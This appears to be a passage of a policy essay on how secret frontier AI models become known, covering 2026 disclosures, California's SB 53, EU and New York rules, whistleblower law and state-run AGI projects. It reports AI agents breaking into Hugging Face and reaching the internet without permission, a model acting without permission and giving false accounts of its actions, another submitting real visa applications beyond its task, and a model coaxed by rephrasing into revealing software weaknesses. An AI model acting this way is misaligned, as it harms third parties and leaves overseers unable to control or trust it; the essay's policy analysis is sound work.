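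In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Mythos and that the model scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model, on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A rival would discount some of this because Anthropic wrote it for a product launch, but would still get a fair idea of how capable the model was. The draft left out how Anthropic had made the model.

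The leak probably brought the news forward by weeks rather than months, since the draft already had a publication date and some customers were testing the model. The same files described a private retreat in England where the heads of large European companies would try out unreleased Claude capabilities. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic later limited Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, because the model can exploit the weaknesses it finds in software. Access helps each partner protect its own systems, but it also means that some of the partner's employees know what the model can do.

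Five days after the first report, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) described a second accident at the company, this time involving its programming tool, Claude Code. Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate, but even one a year would mean a monthly risk of about 8%, well above the hypothetical 3% per channel in the earlier example of how secrets leak.

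### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. It had already called in outside investigators and told the police. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on 20 July without naming a culprit.

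That same day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which had been taking a test of hacking skills, and it said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" as the models involved. A week later it described the second model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had published a separate post about the prototype earlier that week, so the public might have heard of it without the break-in. But both of OpenAI's posts came after Hugging Face had spoken publicly.

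The delay in the table comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which dates the start of reinforcement learning for the prototype and several other research models to May and June. It also reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the agents' activity was. A state that hides a project has to assume that its AI systems will sometimes do things that managers discover only later.

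Hugging Face could not identify the model, but it had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, enough to reconstruct what the agents had done and how quickly. Even if OpenAI had stayed silent, a foreign government that obtained those records could have concluded that somebody had very capable hacking agents. It would not have known whose they were, although investigators might eventually have traced them.

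On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, published their own investigation of the prototype's behaviour. OpenAI said the same day that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A cancelled launch

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model had fallen short in tests of whether a system does what people intend, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It sometimes carried out tasks without asking permission, and it gave false accounts of its actions more often than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved at persisting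 with difficult tasks.

It is not clear how the newspaper first heard of the decision. Jain spoke on the record, so OpenAI did not try to hide it for long. The company was also about to hold its annual developer conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Developers there would naturally have asked what was coming next.

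A rival learned less from this report than from the other three disclosures. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report did not identify them, and no scores for programming or science were published. OpenAI has not said when it trained the model. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* still called the original Astra "our next major model". GPT-6.1 was therefore probably no more than a few months old, though laboratories can develop two versions at once.

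### From training to announcement in eleven days

OpenAI disclosed its mathematics model while the model was still in training. Training started on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and on 8 September the company announced that the model had settled a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. It called the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its newest public model.

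OpenAI made the announcement quickly partly because it feared that others had similar results. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000 as among the most important in mathematics. They set the new model to work that day and had a proof by 5 September. The rumour turned out to be about an Anthropic employee and a New York University professor, who had solved a related but different problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over outside mathematicians' unpublished work. Joliot refused Szilard's pact in 1939 partly because he needed to publish first, and a laboratory that wants credit for a discovery faces similar pressure to publish.

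Later in September, OpenAI claimed the model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not list them. Mathematicians complained they could not check the claim. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Announcing results without evidence had thus created pressure to publish much more.

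The manuscripts are unusually good evidence of how capable a hidden model is, because outsiders can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results also had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected fourteen others on 7 October. Even if many more turn out to be wrong or already known, a rival can still count the proofs that are correct and new.

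It can also estimate how often the model succeeds and how much computing each success takes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so if each group of results answers one of them, roughly 9% led to something the company thought worth publishing. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The work on the fluid equations used about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost about $2 million at the hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens used earlier.

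OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In October the company said it was working to release the model but gave no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

### Why companies, testers and victims talk

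OpenAI had used mathematics to advertise unreleased models before. In February, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. The August results came from an internal version of Astra, and their readers knew that a stronger product was coming. Customers choosing a company, investors, and researchers choosing an employer would all want to know that.

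OpenAI gave a different reason for its September announcement, saying the world should know how fast AI is advancing. Both motives can be sincere, and either leads to publication. Mathematicians also push for disclosure. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, with details of the model, prompts and compute, and not to use them as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

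Outside testers publish because their work would otherwise be of little use to the public. Their findings also help the companies, and OpenAI cited tests by Britain's AISI in July as evidence of how capable its models had become. But testers usually need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so this is one of the easier channels for a state to close. By closing it, the state would lose an independent check on what its model might do. If it kept working with AISI, an ally would know how capable the model was, and the secret could leak from there, as the Manhattan Project's first known leak to Moscow came from Britain.

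Victims' disclosures are harder to control. Hugging Face wanted to warn its users and get help, and it had no reason to protect whoever had attacked it. An American agency might persuade an American company to wait before disclosing an attack, but it would have little influence over a foreign one.

In all four cases the developer also confirmed that the model was real. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have denied it for long, since they depend on the trust of customers and governments. A state project could have refused to comment, leaving Fortune with a draft web page that might have been a hoax and Hugging Face with an unsolved break-in. Rivals learned much of what they did from the developers' confirmations, and a government can withhold confirmation more easily than it can prevent an accident.

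### The secrets that have not come out

The table can only include models whose secrecy failed, so the short delays for these four may be a poor guide to how long secrets usually last. Suppose ten hidden models begin training on the same day, and five become known after two months and the other five after twenty. Someone who looks after a year will find five models with an average delay of two months, although the true average is eleven. A list of British cryptographic secrets compiled from public sources in 1975 would have missed Ellis's and Cocks's work for the same reason.

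OpenAI wrote in August that it had begun training "multiple new research models" in May and June that it did not plan to release. Only one of them caused the Hugging Face break-in. The public knows that at least one other existed but not how capable it was. The prototype might have remained unknown if its agents had not attacked anyone.

If a company publishes its accounts, its spending puts an upper limit on how many training runs it could have done, and that limit is tightest for the biggest runs. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 leave room for up to 59 runs the size of GPT-5's, at the earlier rough estimate of $100 million each, which is far too many to rule anything out. But they leave room for only five runs ten times as large.

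The laboratories' own records would be better evidence. If an auditor picked 30 past training runs at random from the logs and found that all had become public within eight months, it would be unlikely that as many as 10% of runs stay secret longer. If 10% did, the chance of a sample of 30 including none of them would be only 4% (0.9³⁰). The sample would have to include runs that never led to a product, and the auditor would need to know that the logs were complete.

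Two independently compiled lists of hidden models could also help estimate how many exist. For example, if journalists have found six, former employees can name eight, and four are on both lists, then the employees know of two thirds of the journalists' models. If they also know of two thirds of all hidden models, there are about twelve in total. The two lists together contain ten, which leaves about two that neither group has found. The method fails for projects so secret that neither group could have heard of them, which is the kind a state would try to build.

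A foreign intelligence service with a source inside a laboratory could know about a model long before the public does, as Soviet intelligence knew about the Manhattan Project. The dates in the table are therefore the latest at which a well-informed rival could have found out.

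## California's SB 53: disclosure duties and whistleblowers against secrecy

The four hidden models of 2026 became known without anyone invoking a law, but California has required some disclosure since 1 January 2026 under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all headquartered in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency rather than giving the state control.

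### Who must publish, and what

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The first 100,000 chips at Colossus, running at 35% of their peak speed, would reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. But GPT-5 would fall short at Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 is at about one-seventeenth of the threshold. As methods improve, more models near the frontier could fall below it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

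A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how it responds to that risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must also involve an AI that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

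When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report with the model's intended uses, summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part in the testing. Release means making the model available to others, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. The law would therefore not have required a report on OpenAI's research prototype, and a laboratory can use a model in-house for years and let a government agency test it without ever publishing one.

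SB 53 therefore doesn't affect the secrecy of a company's methods, and it ends secrecy about a model's capability level only when customers could test the model anyway. The frameworks may be more useful to thieves than to competing researchers, because they must describe how the company protects unreleased weights. Google had already disclosed some information of this kind. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) quotes Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 was aligned with SL2, the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels. Google is thus an exception to the FAR.AI speaker's claim that no laboratory states its security level.

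Companies may redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### What only the state sees

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models in-house. The summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. The office receives these summaries and incident reports through a confidential online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

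A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But few events qualify as critical safety incidents, and the theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign state stole the best American model, the company would not have to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt, although a listed company might have to tell its investors.

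The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only staff with a specific need may see reports on in-house use. The office and the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without company names. With so few laboratories at the frontier, people in the industry may be able to guess the names.

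The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its average rate in the first half of 2026.

### The first year

Most of what companies publish under SB 53 resembles what they published before it. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. The law adds a possible penalty for companies that break their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and denied any violation.

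The public does not yet know how many incidents companies have reported. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and an August 2026 copy of the official listing, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. The year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, may not have required a report, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also trigger a report, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test counts as such a test.

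Newsom asked state agencies in September to recommend how to extend reporting to such cases. Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) also want the government to hear enough about serious incidents. Their Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, *Trust but Verify*, defends the basic bargain, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims, because it produces evidence while nobody is sure what stricter rules should require. Some of the contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

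### Whom the law protects when they speak

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and monthly updates on their response to each complaint.

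SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and may exclude engineers who train models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing it in this way. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, including violations of SB 53, which narrows the gap somewhat. A company violates SB 53 if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

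Protected employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the relevant responsibility. The act does not protect them if they go to a newspaper, so it gives little help to an employee who wants to warn the public, even when nothing is classified.

Daniel Kokotajlo faced that problem at OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains why ordinary whistleblower laws did little to protect people like him. Those laws cover employees who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried him were not illegal.

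The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would protect more people than SB 53, covering former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A state that wants to hide its lead should welcome such reports, since a laboratory's own staff may be the first to notice that its model weights are poorly guarded.

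Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Brussels, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act also applies to American laboratories that sell in Europe. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and Epoch estimates that GPT-5 exceeds it. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission can learn of a model before training ends if the company intends to sell it in the EU.

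The Commission's AI Office can also ask for technical documentation, including a model's architecture, number of weights, training compute and test results. Epoch AI has no figure for GPT-5.5's training compute, but the AI Office can request one. National authorities in the member states may ask too. The act requires all of them to protect trade secrets, but a secret could still leak from any of them.

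| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | August 2025 | January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | without undue delay | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

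Companies have more reason to fear EU penalties than California's. If Anthropic's annual revenue were twice its revenue for the first half of 2026, an EU fine of 3% of that annual revenue would be nearly $1 billion.

New York's law creates an office to oversee large developers. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with California's SB 53 because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

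The EU act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, or research before a model reaches the market. A government could therefore legally hide a model from EU regulators by never letting the laboratory sell it in Europe. But if the hidden model had produced training data for a product sold there, the product's documentation might mention it, as DeepSeek's report on V3 mentioned R1 a month before R1 came out.

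### If the government classified a model

The government normally cannot classify a model that a laboratory trains with its investors' money. It could, however, classify a model that a laboratory built for it under contract, or the results of its own tests on a commercial model. CAISI has had early access to unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it the same access in May 2026, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026).

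SB 53 would do little to prevent secrecy required by the federal government. The company could redact anything that federal law forbids it to publish. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A large redaction in a published report would at least show rivals that something was missing, but they would not have even that clue if a contract forbade the company to publish any report.

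If the project were classified, an employee of the laboratory who spoke out would risk much more than Kokotajlo, who risked his shares. An American official may share classified information only with someone whom an agency has found trustworthy, who has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and who needs the information for their work. A reporter meets none of these conditions, and California's attorney general would usually not meet them either. An employee who told either of them about the model's abilities could go to prison for up to ten years under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not allowed defendants to argue that the disclosure served the public.

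The employee could still go to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency, or in many cases to the intelligence committees of Congress. Federal law protects many contractors' employees from retaliation when they use these routes. But an agency can end a career by withdrawing a security clearance, and courts generally will not review whether the withdrawal was justified. Leaving the project would not restore the freedom to speak. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's approval, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

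If the laboratory fired the employee and the case went to court, SB 53 would require the company to prove that it had other reasons, but those reasons might themselves be classified. The federal government can keep such evidence out of a civil case under the state-secrets privilege, and federal courts have dismissed lawsuits when the privilege prevented a defendant from presenting a valid defence. The requirement that the company prove its reasons, which is meant to help the employee, could therefore lead a court to dismiss the case. In a criminal trial, judges can let prosecutors replace secret documents with summaries. If a summary would not be fair to the accused, the government may have to reveal the secret or drop the charge.

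The privilege can also hide ordinary negligence. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report, even though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained hardly any detail about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force had not deceived the courts, because the report could have revealed something about how the aircraft worked.

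### Secrecy for private inventions

Two older laws can impose secrecy on private work that the government neither paid for nor controls. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, federal agencies can have the patent office order an inventor to keep an application secret for up to a year, and the order can be renewed. Roughly 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978, the NSA obtained orders against two private inventions for scrambling messages, but withdrew both within months after the inventors complained publicly.

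The act is poorly suited to algorithmic secrets because it works through patent applications, and a laboratory that wants to keep a training method to itself does not apply for a patent.

The Atomic Energy Act goes further. It makes information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their materials secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 a federal judge used this law to stop the American magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had no access to secret documents. The government abandoned the case six months later, after others had published similar material.

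No comparable law covers AI. Under the judge's 1979 reasoning, a model that worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb from public texts might produce secret information, but the law would leave its training method to the laboratory. Congress could extend the idea to AI training, but it would have trouble deciding which methods to cover. Few people outside governments had any reason to design a hydrogen bomb, while the methods behind frontier models overlap with ordinary software written all over the world. A law that covered those methods would make academics criminals, and it would not bind the researchers at DeepSeek.

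### What secrecy would remove

People who favour secrecy have a reasonable case against disclosure laws. A rival can learn how capable an unreleased model is from a summary of its dangers. A thief can use a description of security measures to plan, and every official who receives a report is another target for spies. SB 53 also binds American laboratories much more than Chinese ones, if the Chinese laboratories continue to train with less compute.

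However, secrecy also protects officials from people who would object to what they are doing. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. An official memorandum of 1947 ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public learned some of the patients' names only in 1993, from a newspaper. Current rules forbid agencies to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the people who could notice a breach are mostly inside the project.

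The Hugging Face break-in is a closer example. OpenAI's managers had missed the early signs, and outsiders investigated only after Hugging Face made the attack public. If the agents had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it. The disagreement is largely about whether a small group of well-informed insiders can be trusted to catch such mistakes alone.

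### Reporting in confidence

Confidential reports to government are the obvious compromise, and Delaney and Acharya argue for them in detail. They say officials cannot follow what laboratories are building in-house, so the federal government should require companies to disclose their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them. CAISI could test models earlier in development, and government experts could help companies defend themselves against foreign spies.

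Confidential reporting would make a lead only somewhat harder to keep secret. In the earlier example, with five channels that each had a 3% chance a month of exposing the secret, it had a 40% chance of lasting six months. If the laboratory also reported to California, Brussels and CAISI, and each had a 1% monthly chance of leaking (an invented figure), that chance would fall to 33%. If it reported only to CAISI, the chance would be 38%. A government that wants to hide a lead would gain more by fixing the laboratories' own weaknesses than by stopping these reports.

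The 1% could be too low. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's models. Officials need far less access than that to do their job, since a report can describe a model's abilities and safeguards without including the weights or a key to use them.

Uncertainty about who would act on the reports is a bigger weakness of this arrangement than confidentiality. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and CAISI is part of a government that wants to win the race it would be overseeing. California has less stake in secrecy, so it is the more independent check, but it would lose access first if the information were classified, because its officials generally lack clearances. A federal system would need someone with both clearance and a reason to object, such as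 an inspector general or a congressional committee led by the opposition.

Recipients of disclosures also need the power to order a halt. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a state report of 16 November that recommends giving independent verifiers access to models throughout development and having them pass unredacted findings to regulators. Officials could order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The state would also gain the authority to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

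None of this is law yet. On 26 November Newsom had less than six weeks left in office and was still waiting for legislative leaders to agree before calling a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

Washington might also override the states. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A draft bill from June 2026 would have suspended such laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Since then the Democrats have won both houses of Congress. One of the draft's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting the related FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame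 and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

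## A state-run AGI project: what government control could hide

Disclosure laws such as California's assume that private companies build frontier models. Some people expect or want the American government to take over the work, partly because a state, unlike a company, doesn't need customers or investors and so doesn't have to explain itself to them. This project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or go on to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at all mental work.

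Nationalisation means the state owns a laboratory or runs it completely. Under soft nationalisation, the state gradually gains control through contracts, export rules, security demands and oversight, while shareholders still own the company.

### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state-run AGI project in "The Project", chapter IV of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the American government to have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalisation, because the laboratories could work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

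Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is reason enough for the project. He thinks a private company probably cannot stop China from stealing its weights once China makes that a top priority. A government project could vet researchers thoroughly, monitor them constantly, make them work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping and limit their freedom to leave.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. After a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, Harris and Harris tried to work out how such a programme could succeed. Laboratory researchers told them that a single algorithmic insight could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. The Harrises recommend assuming that the Chinese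 government already knows every algorithmic secret the American laboratories have. If that assumption is correct, a state project could protect only the algorithmic secrets discovered after it began.

Other people want government ownership for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, does not trust wealthy owners with such a dangerous technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, interprets President Trump's June 2026 remark about making the companies "a partnership in this revolution" as openness to partial government ownership. Ownership alone would hide very little. If the government held a fifth of Anthropic's shares, the company would still publish accounts and sell Claude. To hide a lead, the government would have to control what a laboratory publishes, whom it hires and what it sells.

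### Control without ownership

Full nationalisation would be difficult because several of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars, and Google's AI research is closely tied to the rest of its business. The government could gain much of the same control by requiring approval for large training runs, stationing officials inside laboratories, restricting who may buy the models or taking seats on company boards. If it did enough of this, it would be hard to tell whether it was regulating a laboratory or running it.

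The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, might offer a faster route. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Act read literally lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If a president used it to reserve most advanced computing for a state project, private laboratories could no longer train frontier models, even without being seized. Experts disagree on whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

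Critics of Aschenbrenner's prediction argue that states have usually kept a military edge by controlling only the last steps of production. American companies openly make electricity, steel and jet engines, while the government guards the design of the B-2 bomber that depends on them. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of the supply chain. If a frontier model is more like electricity than a nuclear weapon, the government could leave the model on the market and hide only the military data, tools and training added to it.

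That argument depends on how much a model can do before anyone adapts it for military use. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos because the model could already exploit weaknesses in software, so hacking may require little adaptation. Planning supplies or analysing intelligence probably requires more, because the model needs information that only the armed forces have. In either case, hiding the adaptation would conceal how the military uses AI, but rivals could still measure the lead in frontier models by testing the commercial versions.

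In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) would give up most of the secrecy. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief AI officer. They prefer a public, civilian programme like Apollo. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion now. They think knowledge about AI has spread too widely for anyone to keep it secret, and that trying would slow American progress and make the public more suspicious. They also fear a contest between huge state construction projects, because China is very good at building them. They would still protect the most expensive models from theft.

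The strongest disagreement is over how a lead would matter. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months' lead in superintelligence could decide a war, so losing the secret would be a disaster. Chessen and Martell expect the advantage to go to the country that uses AI most widely across its economy, and a secret model is hard to use widely. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both central management and state ownership, and notes that people have demanded political control during every major technological revolution. That history is a reason for caution about such demands, but it does not settle whether AI is more like the internet or nuclear weapons.

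### What Washington did in 2026

The American government tightened its control over AI laboratories several times in 2026, mostly to influence how people use the models rather than to hide them. Its longest dispute was with Anthropic. Claude was already running in classified military systems when the company refused in February to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation ended the company's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its technology, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

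The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

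Two of the three judges on the Washington court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send out updates, and the court did not require evidence that the company had tampered with anything, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that reasoning, almost any developer that keeps control of its model could be a risk to the government that uses it, so officials who accept it have a reason to want full control of the models they depend on. But the dispute left the Pentagon with less access to one of the strongest laboratories, and the lawsuits made the details public.

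In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Media reports traced the order to Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to reveal software weaknesses by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and argued that competing models could find the same ones. The government thus got both models off the market almost overnight without owning a share of the company. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that such orders could discourage research and that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

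Washington's general policy was looser. In late September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI policy. (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

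The task force has started with incident reporting. Earlier in October, Anthropic had disclosed that a model in testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form but went to the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting system. Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk (2026), though the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

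On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It recommends ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents go beyond their instructions, including technical controls, monitoring and shutting the agents down. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The NSA, one of the most secretive US agencies, was asking laboratories to publish more about what goes wrong while they train and test their systems.

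The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates cases involving AI, including misuse by foreign states, and serves as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force may help prosecute people who steal secrets, but it gives the government no control over laboratories.

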